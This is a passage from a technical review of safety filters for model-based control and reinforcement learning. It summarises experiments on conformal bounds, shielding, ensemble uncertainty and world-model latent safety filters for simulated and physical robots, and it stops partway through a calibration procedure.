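If a new problem comes from the same distribution as the practice problems, the real path stays within this distance of the prediction with at least 90% probability. This method, conformal prediction, needs no assumption about why the model is wrong. The probability is an average over problems, so the bound may fail more than 10% of the time on some kinds of problem.

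The first test used a simulated vehicle that steers at constant speed. The vehicle was 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% slower than the model assumed. Its steering matched the model, so its path was a copy of the planned one, shrunk towards the starting point by the same percentage. When the vehicle should have been 15 units from the start, a 5% error left it 0.75 units from its planned position and a 20% error left it 3 units away. The goal had a radius of only 5 units, and five obstacles with radii of 1 to 3 units stood in a square 25 units wide.

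For each amount of slowdown, Natraj and colleagues used 100 practice problems and 100 test problems, and set target completion rates from 30% to 90%. In every case, the vehicle completed its plans more often than the target, and more often than it completed untightened plans. The advantage over untightened plans grew with the model error. But the planner found fewer plans, because larger obstacles and a smaller goal left less room. Natraj and colleagues describe this loss as moderate and show the vehicle's results only as curves.

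The second test used a neural network to model a simulated quadrotor subject to random disturbances. About 55% of plans succeeded without tightening. With tightening, the share rose from about 80% to 100% as the target rose from 30% to 90%. These success rates count only problems for which the method found a plan.

The planner in these tests was a random tree search rather than MPC. The machine carried out each plan without correcting it, so errors accumulated over the whole path. An MPC controller would observe its position and replan, and would probably need less tightening. Collisions and missed goals were also counted as the same kind of failure. The slower vehicle could fail in either way, so the results don't show whether a larger speed error is tolerable for avoiding obstacles than for reaching the goal.

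### One learned model for planning and safety

*Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) uses a single neural network model for both planning and checking safety. At each step, its simplest planner generates 100 random sequences of 10 actions. The model predicts the path each sequence would produce, and the planner adds up the reward and the time spent in a forbidden region along that path. Among the sequences with the least forbidden time, the planner picks the one with the highest reward and carries out its first action. Two other versions replace the random search with an evolutionary one.

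In one test task, a two-link pendulum earned more reward the higher its tip was, but the tip was not allowed above a certain height. Without the safety rule, the simplest planner spent 24.8% of the time in the forbidden region. The rule reduced this to 1.1%, but the average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.35. One of the evolutionary planners also spent 1.1% of the time there but earned 1.64, so some of the lost reward was due to poor search rather than the safety rule. On a single pendulum with a forbidden range of angles, the rule reduced forbidden time from 1.5% to 0.35% and slightly improved the reward. Paolo and colleagues suggest that ruling out one side made the search easier.

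The remaining violations may come from the planner rather than from model error. Guided Safe Shooting has no terminal safe set, so it counts a plan as safe if nothing goes wrong within 10 steps. With 0.1 s steps, a car using this rule could approach the wall at 20 m/s until it was about 20 m away, too late to stop, even with a perfect model. The planner may also miss a safe action sequence when it tries only 100. Paolo and colleagues warn that a wrong model could easily lead the agent into unsafe states, but they did not vary the model's accuracy to measure this.

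Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, separate planning from the safety check but base both on one learned model. The model adds a learned correction to inaccurate physical equations. It is control-affine, which means that for a given state the predicted next state is a fixed part plus a part proportional to the action:

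x′ = f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u

This form makes it quick to find the nearest action that satisfies a barrier condition. The controller works in two stages:

1. A sampling planner tries 500 random action sequences and combines them, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost. For each training episode it draws the model's learned coefficients at random from the range that fits the data, which encourages exploration.
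2. A filter finds the closest action to the planner's choice for which h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) + m. Here h is the barrier function, γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that limits how fast h may fall, and m is a margin calculated from recent prediction errors. The filter uses the best estimate of the coefficients instead of a random draw.

They tested this on a simulated cart balancing a pole and on a simulated quadrotor. The cart's physical equations had a cart mass 50% too high, half the true pole mass and a pole 20% too short. The quadrotor's had a mass 20% too low and no wind. A run counted as safe only if h stayed positive in every training episode. Each share comes from 100 runs:

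| Method | Cart and pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier planning method without a safety filter | 0% | 0% |
| Zhou and colleagues' planner and filter, no margin | 19% | 0% |
| The same planner and filter with the margin | 100% | 98% |

The violations without the margin were tiny. The lowest value of h averaged −0.013 for the cart and −0.029 for the quadrotor, on a scale where the centre of the safe set has the value 1. The learned model was accurate enough to bring the machine almost exactly to the boundary, but because the planner kept pushing it there, even a small error made most runs unsafe. A small margin prevented nearly all of these failures. Without the filter, the same planner and model earned about as much reward on the cart as planning with the true dynamics, so the model was good enough for the task but not for a safety check without a margin.

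That result is evidence against the idea that safety requires less model accuracy, but it depends on how runs are scored. A single violation of any size makes a run unsafe, whereas a small loss of reward hardly changes the average. Zhou and colleagues also varied the margin, not the model's accuracy.

Another drawback of sharing a model is that the same error can affect both the plan and the safety check. If the car's planner and filter both assume that the brakes can slow it at 8 m/s², the filter approves every late-braking plan the planner produces. A separate filter that assumes 5 m/s² would stop the car in time. The two-model controller of Aswani and colleagues has this protection, but Guided Safe Shooting does not. The method of Zhou and colleagues relies on its safety margin, as would any robot whose MPC and safety check share a model.

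Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, use the same ensemble of neural networks for policy training and for a predictive safety filter. To guard against model exploitation, they restrict the filter's plans to states and actions where the networks largely agree. In simulation, the agent broke fewer limits than with an earlier neural-network filter without this restriction, and earned similar rewards. The version they tested used simplifications that invalidate the formal guarantee.

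None of these experiments measures how much model error is tolerable in the cost and how much in the constraints. The compressor simulation kept the safety model fixed and improved the performance model. The opposite test would keep the cost model accurate, make the constraint model steadily worse, and record collisions and reward separately.

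## Simulation experiments with models learned from state data

An agent can also learn the filter's model while it learns the task. Goodall and Belardinelli's approximate model-based shielding starts with neither a dynamics model nor a backup policy, and needs only a label for whether each visited state is a failure. The agent learns a model, a task policy and a backup policy together, and a filter uses the model to choose which policy acts.

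### Handing over when the predicted risk is too high

At every step, the filter makes the following check:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The model simulates that action and then 14 more steps with the task policy in charge. It repeats this 512 times, because both the model and the policy involve chance.
3. A separate network, the safety critic, estimates the cost of failures beyond the simulated steps. This extends the check to n = 30 steps.
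4. The filter counts the simulated paths without a failure. If their share is at least 1 − Δ + ε, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy acts, which has learned inside the model to avoid failures and ignore reward.

Δ is the highest acceptable probability of failure within n steps, and ε allows for error in the estimate. The researchers set Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.09, so at least 99% of the 512 paths must be safe, and the filter rejects an action if more than five fail.

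Unlike model predictive shielding, which simulates the backup policy, this filter simulates the task policy. It therefore hands control to the backup policy whenever the task policy fails in simulation, even if switching several steps later would still prevent the failure. It also doesn't check that the backup policy can rescue the agent. The guarantee covers only the actions that the filter accepts, and safety after a handover depends on how well the backup policy has learned.

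The guarantee has two conditions. The filter must simulate enough paths:

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

where δ is the probability that the estimate is off by more than ε. For δ = 1% this requires about 1,300 paths, and 512 paths give δ = 25%. The formula is pessimistic when the risk is low, however. If the model put the risk at 5%, about 26 of the 512 paths would fail on average, and the chance of seeing five or fewer would be below one in a million.

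The condition on the model is much harder to meet. In every state, the total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state probabilities must be at most ε/n, which is 0.003 with these settings. Even this limit is too loose, because the proof uses a bound of nα/2 on how much an error of α per step can change the failure probability, and the change comes close to nα in the example from Lobel and Parr. Halving the limit to ε/(2n), or 0.0015, fixes the proof.

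*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extends the theorem to continuous states. It measures error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, and its limit of ε²/(2n²) implies the stricter figure. For a machine with Gaussian noise of known size, the model would have to predict the average next state to within 0.3% of the noise's standard deviation.

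Few learned models could meet this limit, even if it applied only in states relevant to safety. The 2023 paper gives a formula for how much data a model built by counting transitions would need. If each of four actions could lead to only four next states, keeping the error within 0.003 with 99% confidence would require trying each action about 14 million times in a state. The agents in the experiments had 10 million interactions in total, so the results show how well the method works without its guarantee.

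### Fewer violations, but still thousands

The bounds are simplest when the agent observes the full state, but the experiments used images. In the 2023 tests, agents used a world model called DreamerV3 to play five Atari games from the screen. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that accurately predicting the next latent also limits the error in the underlying state if the latent retains everything relevant from past observations, a condition they did not test.

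Each game had its own failure rules. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, the agent must not be hit, run out of oxygen or surface without a rescued diver. The table gives the number of violations during training for three agents that all used DreamerV3:

| Game | No safety method | Penalty for violations | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
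| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield reduced violations by 21% (Enduro) to 97% (KungFuMaster) compared with no safety method. The best scores were about the same or higher, and in Seaquest the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550. Goodall and Belardinelli think this is because avoiding violations also helps win these games. They ran each agent only once per game, so the smaller differences could be luck. In Enduro, an older algorithm with no shield and no dynamics model had only 108,000 violations.

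The 2024 experiments used Safety Gym, in which simulated robots must reach goals without entering hazards, again with camera images as input. With the shield alone, returns varied widely. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the task policy kept heading for the goal through a hazard while the backup policy kept braking, so each counteracted the other. This is likely because the task policy trains inside the model without the shield, so it is never overruled during that training.

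They therefore penalised the task policy for predicted violations and tried three forms of the penalty. Over five runs on each of three tasks, the shielded agents had 37–59% as many violations as an agent with a penalty but no shield. The shielded agents also learned more slowly, and on the hardest task their average returns were between 9.2 and 10.6, compared with 15.8 without the shield.

On one task, the researchers trained for 10 million steps instead of 1 million. The shielded agents committed 17,000 to 19,000 violations, compared with 46,000 for the unshielded agent. Two of them nearly matched the unshielded agent's return, while the one with the simplest penalty became unstable. The shorter runs on this task had already produced 9,000 to 14,000 violations, so the violation rate fell steeply after the first million steps. The shield can offer little protection early in training because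 the model, the backup policy and the safety critic are still poor.

These experiments use the same model to train both policies and to check actions, so a hazard missing from the model affects both policies and the check. The experiments therefore can't show whether checking actions requires less model accuracy than optimising a policy.

### A filter that avoids uncertain predictions

Eisele and colleagues deal with unreliable predictions by treating them as failures. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, repeats this cycle:

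1. It fits seven neural networks to the recorded transitions. The states and actions for which the networks largely agree form the trusted region.
2. It trains a filter by reinforcement learning, entirely inside the model. The filter earns 1 for every step that the simulated machine stays both out of the failure set and in the trusted region. Leaving either ends the simulation and costs 100.
3. It trains a new task policy, partly in the model and partly in the environment, while the filter corrects unsafe actions.
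4. It adds the new transitions to the data. The trusted region grows, so the next filter can permit more.

For each state, the filter draws a boundary that divides the possible actions into permitted and forbidden ones. If the task policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted one. The filter specifies the boundary with a vector u whose length is between 0 and 1. When each part of an action a ranges from −1 to 1, the permitted actions are those with

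w · a ≥ (2‖u‖ − 1)‖w‖₁, where w = u/‖u‖

and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's components. On a cart that can push left or right, u = 0.75 permits only pushes to the right of at least half strength. A vector with a length near 0 permits almost everything, and one with a length near 1 permits almost nothing. During training, a small penalty on the length discourages needless restrictions.

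The filter's value function measures safety in time instead of distance. If Q is the expected discounted reward from a state, the expected number of steps before the simulated machine leaves the permitted region is at least

ln[(1 − Q/100)/2] / ln 0.99

A value of 0 corresponds to at least 69 steps and a value of 50 to at least 138. These bounds hold for the exact value under the model, but the trained network only approximates that value.

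Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated machines. The first, CartPole, has four state variables and consists of a cart balancing a pole. It fails if the cart moves more than 4.8 units from the centre of its track or the pole tilts more than 24°. The goal is 4.1 units from the centre, so the agent has to drive fast towards the end of the track and stop within the last 0.7 units without dropping the pole.

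The second, Walker, is a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six actions. It fails if its height leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2 or its torso tilts more than about 52°. Some states are unsafe because the robot has pushed off too hard and nothing it does in the air can keep it below the upper height limit.

The experiments compared Dyna-SAuR with three other methods, using ten runs each. PPO-Lagrangian has no dynamics model and only limits the expected number of failures. DH-RL learns a filter by trial and error in the environment. Infoprop-Dyna uses the same kind of model as Dyna-SAuR but has no filter.

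Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of them on both machines, and at most one failure per run on CartPole. Among the three safe methods, it earned the highest return on CartPole and matched PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna earned more than all three on both machines, perhaps partly because it could enter states that the filter forbids, some dangerous and others only unfamiliar. On Walker, Dyna-SAuR's return soon stopped rising, which Eisele and colleagues attribute to the trusted region being hard to expand when there are many state variables.

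Other CartPole tests removed one part of the method at a time. Dyna-SAuR normally starts many of its simulations 10 to 50 steps before an earlier failure, when a good filter might still have prevented it. Without these starting states and others taken from successful runs, the number of failures rose. Without the penalty on restrictions, the filter was still safe but the return fell. When the filter had to output the boundary's coefficients directly, as in DH-RL, it never became reliable. All these versions used the same kind of model, so a good model is not enough to produce a good filter.

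### How accurate the trusted predictions were

Eisele and colleagues also measured the model's error, using the first five models from one CartPole run. They took two slices through the state space, one varying the cart's position and speed with the pole upright and stationary, and the other varying the pole's angle and speed with the cart stationary in the centre. They applied 32 actions to both the model and the simulator at each of 6,561 points per slice.

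Inside the trusted region, every predicted next state was within 0.01 of the true one. The model was also accurate well beyond the region, so the filter rejected some usable predictions. The low failure count on CartPole is therefore evidence that a model accurate only in a limited region can be good enough if there is a reliable way to recognise that region. It doesn't show that a model with large errors everywhere would be good enough.

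The check covers only single steps, but the filter has to look about 100 steps ahead. If errors of 0.01 per step all pointed in the same direction and neither grew nor shrank, they would add up to 1 after 100 steps, more than the 0.7 units between the goal and the end of the track. Real errors probably cancel to some extent, but the researchers did not measure this. They also reported no such check for Walker, where contact with the ground makes prediction harder.

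The models also needed a lot of data to be accurate in a limited region. Before Dyna-SAuR started, a stabilising controller collected 30,000 transitions on CartPole, and a partly trained walking policy collected 4 million on Walker. The researchers added random actions to cover more possibilities. Walker needed more data because its filter has to evaluate half of a six-dimensional range of actions in each state. This phase had no safety constraints, and the failure counts exclude it. The comparison is fair because the other methods had the same number of interactions before counting began, but the counts do not measure the total number of failures involved in learning to be safe.

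### A correct safety model beside an outdated task model

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses a separate safety model, rather than the learned model, to determine what is safe. Engineers supply the safety model and a fallback controller. Dyna-Q is a simple algorithm for small problems that stores a value for every state and action in a table and improves these values with both real and simulated steps.

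The safety model lists every state that could follow each action, without probabilities or rewards, so in that respect it needs less information than a task model. But the guarantee holds only if the list is complete, because a single missing transition could lead to a collision.

At each step, the shield checks whether the learned policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If it would not, the shield copies the learned values for nearby states and updates the copy by simulating only safe actions in the agent's learned model. The agent then chooses its next action from the updated copy. Because the safety model checks that action before the agent carries it out, an error in the agent's learned model can lead to a poor route but never to a collision.

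Jin and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid and then changed the grid without retraining the agent. In one test, new obstacles blocked the learned route, and the agent hit them when it had no shield. With a simple shield that replaced unsafe actions with a stop, the agent stayed in front of the obstacles forever. With the predictive shield, the agent moved in a loop when N = 0 but reached the goal when N = 1, taking 6% more steps than the shortest route on average over several starting cells. Raising N to 2 reduced this to 5% more steps but increased the computing time per step from 1.2 to 1.8 s.

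In the other test, a gate on the learned route was closed until the third time step. An agent retrained on the new grid always took a detour of 13 steps. With the predictive shield and N = 1, the agent started on the detour, turned back when the gate opened, and arrived four steps earlier. The simple shield did slightly better than the predictive one because waiting at the gate happened to be the best choice.

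The agent's learned model was out of date in both tests, but this added only a few steps. Aswani and colleagues found the same benefit from separating the learned model from the safety model. However, the safety model always matched the current grid, so the tests don't show how much error it could tolerate. It would also become very conservative with moving obstacles. Jin and colleagues point out that an obstacle moving up to one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid.

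### Whether filtering has to cost performance

The filtered agents in Safety Gym and on Walker earned less reward than the agents without a filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this loss is avoidable if the filter is perfect. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. Here, an action is safe if it is certain to lead to a state in the largest possible safe set.

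Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes a in state s. The best value the agent can reach with the filter in place satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the state that follows φ(s, a), and E is the average over chance. Every output of φ is a safe action, and every safe action is an output of φ, since the filter leaves it alone. Maximising over all proposals therefore gives the same result as maximising over the safe actions, so the best filtered policy earns as much as the best policy that never fails. The filter's replacement actions can even be poor ones, because the agent can learn to propose better safe actions itself.

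The proof also assumes that the agent starts in the safe set and that the environment and filter stay the same throughout training. Under these conditions, any learning algorithm that converges without the filter also converges with it. Approximate model-based shielding does not meet them, because its filter changes as the model learns and its task policy is trained without the filter. Dyna-SAuR comes closer, because it trains each new task policy with a fixed filter.

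A filter built on a coarse model can make errors, and even its false alarms may block an action that the best policy needs. The same proof also covers a filter that keeps the machine inside a smaller safe set and permits every action that stays there, but the agent then learns the best policy for the smaller set. If the model's braking rate is 5 m/s² instead of 6, the car can learn to stop smoothly from 40 m away at 20 m/s. It cannot learn to wait until 35 m, because the filter makes it brake earlier.

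Oh and colleagues tested their theorem with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task the car drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. The agent received 72 sensor readings in the first task and 40 in the second. Exact reachability analysis is infeasible with so many variables, so they used reinforcement learning in the simulator to train a backup policy and a network that estimates the safety value, without learning a dynamics model.

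They used these two networks in two filters. The value-based filter accepted an action only if the estimated safety value was above a threshold. The rollout-based filter was a form of model predictive shielding, in which the car had to come safely to a near standstill within 100 simulated steps.

Over five training runs per task, agents with the rollout-based filter had no violations. Agents with the value-based filter had some, but fewer than two comparison methods without a filter. Both filters led to returns at least as high as those of the comparison methods. In the circling task, the agent with the rollout-based filter also achieved clearly higher returns than the one with the value-based filter, and it learned faster than any other agent. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept it from wasting time on unsafe attempts.

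Both filters used the same backup policy, so the difference between them comes mainly from how they classified states. The value-based filter made false-safe errors because its network only approximates the safety value. The researchers also chose its threshold by testing several and keeping the one with the best combination of return and violations, which engineers could not do safely on a real car. The rollout-based filter avoided false-safe errors by simulating the outcome. It still isn't perfect in the theorem's sense, because it rejects safe actions from which its backup policy cannot stop in time. The comparison shows that accurate predictions help a safety check, but it doesn't test a coarse model.

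### What a simulator can measure

In a simulator, researchers can compare a model's prediction with the true next state in any state, including those that would destroy a real machine. They can also count thousands of failures and set the model's error exactly, as in the tests of ConDR with wrong aircraft speeds. In the experiments with learned models, the errors were instead whatever remained after training.

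Researchers could run a suitable experiment with existing methods. They could train CartPole models on 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 transitions, use each model to train both a policy without a filter and a filter for a fixed task policy, and record the returns and failures. If the filter kept preventing failures with models too poor to train a good policy, that would be direct evidence that a safety check can use a coarser model than policy training can.

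Simulation cannot reveal errors that the simulator shares with the learned model. Dyna-SAuR's networks learned from the simulator, so the error of 0.01 measures how far they are from simulated CartPole, not from a physical cart with motor delay, friction and noisy sensors. Simulated failures also cause no damage. At the usual 125 steps a second, Walker's 4 million initial transitions amount to about nine hours of walking with random actions and no protection against falls. A physical robot would need repairs long before it collected that much data.

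## Experiments with world models learned from images

When a robot lifts a bag of sweets, the thousands of pixels in a camera image change in ways too complex to write equations for. A world model learns from recordings to compress images into representations called latents and to predict how those latents change. A safety filter that uses a world model can fail because the predicted latents are wrong, or because the latents lack the information needed to tell safe states from unsafe ones.

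### A safety filter inside a world model

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) introduced the latent safety filter, which has four learned parts:

1. An encoder turns the latest observation into the current latent z.
2. A latent dynamics model predicts the next latent from z and an action.
3. A failure classifier gives each latent a score ℓ(z), which is positive for safe images and negative for failures.
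4. A safety value V(z) and a backup policy come from reinforcement learning on futures that the dynamics model predicts.

V satisfies the discounted safety equation, with the classifier's score in place of the distance to failure. Engineers therefore only have to label failures that have already happened, such as sweets on the table. Learning V identifies the unsafe states that come earlier, such as when the bag has tipped too far to save. The filter accepts an action if V at the predicted next latent state is above a small margin.

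A classifier's score is a poor substitute for a distance. The usual training method penalises a safe image only if its score is below a set value, such as 0.75, so it does not teach the classifier to rank safe images that score above that value. An engineer can use a margin of 5 m to work out how much braking error a car can survive, but a margin of 0.3 on V has no physical meaning, so researchers have to choose it by testing. The filter also switches completely between the task policy and the backup policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* warns that this can hurt task performance and proposes smoother corrections.

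Nakamura and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated car, simulated block lifting and a physical robot arm that had to avoid spilling the contents of a bag. In a later simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. From 1,000 random starts, the arm failed 41% of the time without a filter and 30% with this one.

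### Predictions outside the training data

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) explains how a world model can make an unsafe action look safe. In the paper's example, a car must avoid a round region and a rectangular one, but no training image shows it inside the rectangle. When the model predicts what happens if the car drives into the rectangle, the predicted car jumps to a safe position outside. The safety value is trained on these predictions, so it classifies the drive as safe.

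World models often predict a familiar situation when given an unfamiliar one. The predicted latent then shows a car in an ordinary place, so checking whether it resembles the training data doesn't reveal the error. The filter has to check whether the training data covers the combination of current latent and action.

Seo and colleagues' method, UNISafe, does this with an ensemble of networks trained on the same recordings. Each network predicts a probability distribution for the next latent. The uncertainty u measures how much the distributions differ:

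u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting the second term removes the randomness that all the networks expect, so unpredictable but familiar events do not count as uncertainty. For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ, and whose average predictions are a distance d apart, the formula becomes

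u = ln 2 − ln(1 + e^(−d²/4σ²))

The formula gives u = 0 when the two networks' predictions coincide, 0.38 when they are 2σ apart and almost 0.69 when they are far apart. It does not include the true outcome, so u is also 0 if both networks make the same mistake.

UNISafe counts a transition as a failure if the uncertainty u of the model's prediction exceeds a limit. It then uses the safety value to classify a state as unsafe if the robot is bound to reach a known failure or a transition whose uncertainty exceeds the limit. Dyna-SAuR's trusted region applies the same principle to models learned from state data.

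Seo and colleagues set the limit from held-out recordings, so that most of the familiar trajectories stay below it nearly all the time. This controls how often the filter mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one, but not how many unfamiliar hazards it misses, because the recordings contain no such hazards.

### How well disagreement detects unseen failures

In one test, the simulated car had to stay within 0.6 m of a centre line. The world model learned from 1,000 recordings in which the car never crossed this limit, so its training data contained no failures. The car has only three state variables, so the researchers could calculate the true safe set on a grid and compare it with each filter's classifications.

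| How the filter detects unfamiliar predictions | Unsafe states classified as safe | Safe states classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | 5% | 7% |
| UNISafe, limit raised by 0.3 | 57% | 2% |
| UNISafe, limit lowered by 0.3 | 4% | 15% |
| Familiarity of latent and action together | 13% | 2% |
| Familiarity of the predicted latent alone | 44% | 1% |

The last row confirms that a familiar-looking prediction is weak evidence of safety. The two rows with a changed limit show that the result depends heavily on calibration, since raising the limit slightly made the filter miss more than half of the unsafe states.

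The block test compared the filters on a harder task, using a world model trained on 3,000 recordings of both successes and failures:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only, all else counted as failure | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
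| UNISafe, with expected randomness included in u | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate without reducing the success rate, but it still failed in one in five runs and overrode more than a third of the actions. Including expected randomness in u made the filter so cautious that the arm often ran out of time, and it hardly changed the failure rate.

Seo and colleagues tested the filters on a physical arm after training them on 720 recordings of the block-stacking game Jenga, 90 of which ended in failure. They replayed 50 command sequences that had made the tower collapse, and it fell less often with UNISafe than with the original filter. A person steering the arm could still tilt and pull blocks freely, but UNISafe intervened when the movements became erratic.

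Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a world model can be wrong about familiar situations too. The ensemble is also separate from the world model, so it may not reflect that model's uncertainty.

### A wrong model on which the ensemble agrees

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) created an error that an ensemble could not detect. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. At the same turning rate, the faster car's turning circle is 1.5 times as wide, so a filter that assumes the old speed starts steering away from obstacles too late.

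The car crashed with the original latent safety filter, which could not adapt, and also with UNISafe. UNISafe's networks had all learned from recordings without the slippery zone, so they made the same wrong prediction. Their disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the limit until the collision.

A third filter, ACoFi, adjusts its safety threshold during operation. It compares the safety value of the current state and action with a new estimate made from the next latent, and becomes more cautious if the first value was too high. But both values depended on the same inaccurate model, so the comparison showed no error for several steps after the car entered the zone, and the car crashed with this filter too.

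### Correcting the filter with observed errors

Cao and Bansal's filter measures the model's error directly. At each step, it compares the latent ẑ that the model predicted with the latent z that the encoder computes from the new image:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

It uses recent errors to choose a radius q. Before allowing the next action, it looks for the lowest safety value within that radius of the predicted latent:

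V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

When the predictions are accurate, q is small and V̄ is close to V. The prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone, which increased q and lowered V̄, so the backup policy steered the car away in time.

A method called adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. With Cao and Bansal's settings, a control parameter falls by 0.04 whenever the error exceeds the radius and rises by 0.01 otherwise. A lower parameter makes the next radius larger. These changes balance when the error exceeds the radius one time in five. The filter also caps the radius, because latents too far from the prediction may not correspond to any real situation.

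They prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the capped radius, but it is loose. For the settings in their hardware test and a run of T steps, the limit is

0.45 + 17/T

and it holds for at least 75% of runs if new runs resemble the calibration runs. Over 150 steps, or 10 seconds at the robot's control rate, the error could exceed the radius more than half the time. The theorem also limits errors in the latent, not failures. Robust reachability assumes the most harmful error at every future step, but this filter does so only for the next one, since V comes from the uncorrected model. It also has to observe an error before it can react, so it cannot prevent a failure caused by the first bad prediction.

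### The manipulation tests

Cao and Bansal then compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model had learned from 3,000 recordings, including 1,286 failures. When the only errors were the model's ordinary ones, the new filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others.

They also created mismatch deliberately, either by changing the model's time step from 0.1 s to 0.2 s or 0.05 s, or by giving the model images that were two or four steps old. The new filter kept the highest success rate in these tests and had far fewer failures than the original filter or ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but many of its runs ended with the task unfinished. It kept classifying ordinary latents as unfamiliar and handing control to the backup policy, so the arm stalled. The new filter also left more runs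 unfinished than it had without the mismatch, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption.

The hardware test used an arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Each of four filters ran on 20 recorded failures and 20 recorded successes in each of three conditions, making 480 runs:

| Condition | Recorded failures that the filters prevented |
|---|---|
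| Same conditions as in training | All four filters prevented a significant number |
| A sudden jerk of the dustpan | The new filter and UNISafe prevented many; the original filter and ACoFi prevented few |
| Images ten steps old, or two-thirds of a second | The new filter prevented twice as many as the next best |

UNISafe detected the jerk because the action was unfamiliar. Old images look familiar, which is probably why UNISafe responded too little in the third condition. With 20 recorded failures per condition, a measured rate near 50% could be wrong by more than 20 percentage points. The arm also replayed fixed commands, so these runs could not show whether a filter would make a task policy stall.

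Searching for the lowest safety value raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 ms per step. The arm's controller allowed 67 ms.

### Information that disappears during prediction

If two latents both lack some information, comparing them cannot reveal errors in it. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a driving model whose encoder kept information about an obstacle but whose dynamics model lost it during prediction. A small network could extract this information from the latents that the encoder produced from images, but it did worse on latents that the model predicted further ahead.

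Disagreement within an ensemble did not reveal the loss. When used to detect obstacles, it scored 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The model was adequate for following a lane, and the car completed 81% of its route on average. But the car avoided none of the 28 obstacles when it relied on the model, compared with all 28 when the simulator supplied their coordinates.

### Hazards that the camera does not show

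In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied hazards that are hard to see in ordinary images. They simulated a vehicle on a hot plate that fails if it gets too hot. In the colour images, an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it leaves the plate. They trained one latent safety filter on these images and another on colour images plus infrared images, which show temperature directly.

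With infrared images, the vehicle accelerated off the plate before it overheated, but with colour images alone, it stayed on the plate and burned. The failure classifier's training data showed signs of burning only outside the plate, so the safety value was highest for staying where no burning was visible. The backup policy therefore learned to avoid visible signs of failure without preventing the failure.

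The same thing happened with a physical arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. In 20 trials with colour images alone, it lifted the pan three times. When it also had infrared images, it lifted the pan every time.

Ordinary accuracy did not make the problem obvious. A simple classifier that read the encoder's output for colour images could identify overheated wax with 87% accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe images. With infrared added, the accuracy was 98%. Kim and colleagues therefore also estimated mutual information, which measures how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

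I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

By this measure, colour images removed only 22% of the uncertainty about the wax, while colour and infrared images together removed 85%. The estimate depends on a trained classifier and is a lower bound, so a better classifier might extract more information from the same images.

The extra sensor may be necessary only during training. A third model received colour images but was trained to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the colour camera. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned that lifting the pan reduces the risk of overheating, even though it could not measure the current temperature.

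Failure began when the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image reached 0.75. The filter that used infrared images intervened at an average brightness of 0.70 (standard deviation 0.07). The filter trained with infrared data but run without an infrared camera acted correctly but timed its interventions poorly. It intervened at an average brightness of 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21), often too early.

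### Setting the threshold from recorded failures

A world model may recognise a failure in an image but be unable to predict it. Kim and colleagues tested this with an arm that tilted a bottle of rice. A model trained only on colour images could recognise spilled rice, but it often gave a low probability of a spill just before one happened. A model also trained on another kind of sensor data predicted spills more reliably.

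They left both models unchanged and used conformal calibration to set the probability above which the filter rejects an action. The calibration had three steps:

1. Tilt a full bottle 50 times so that it spills, and record the failure probability that the model predicts before each spill.
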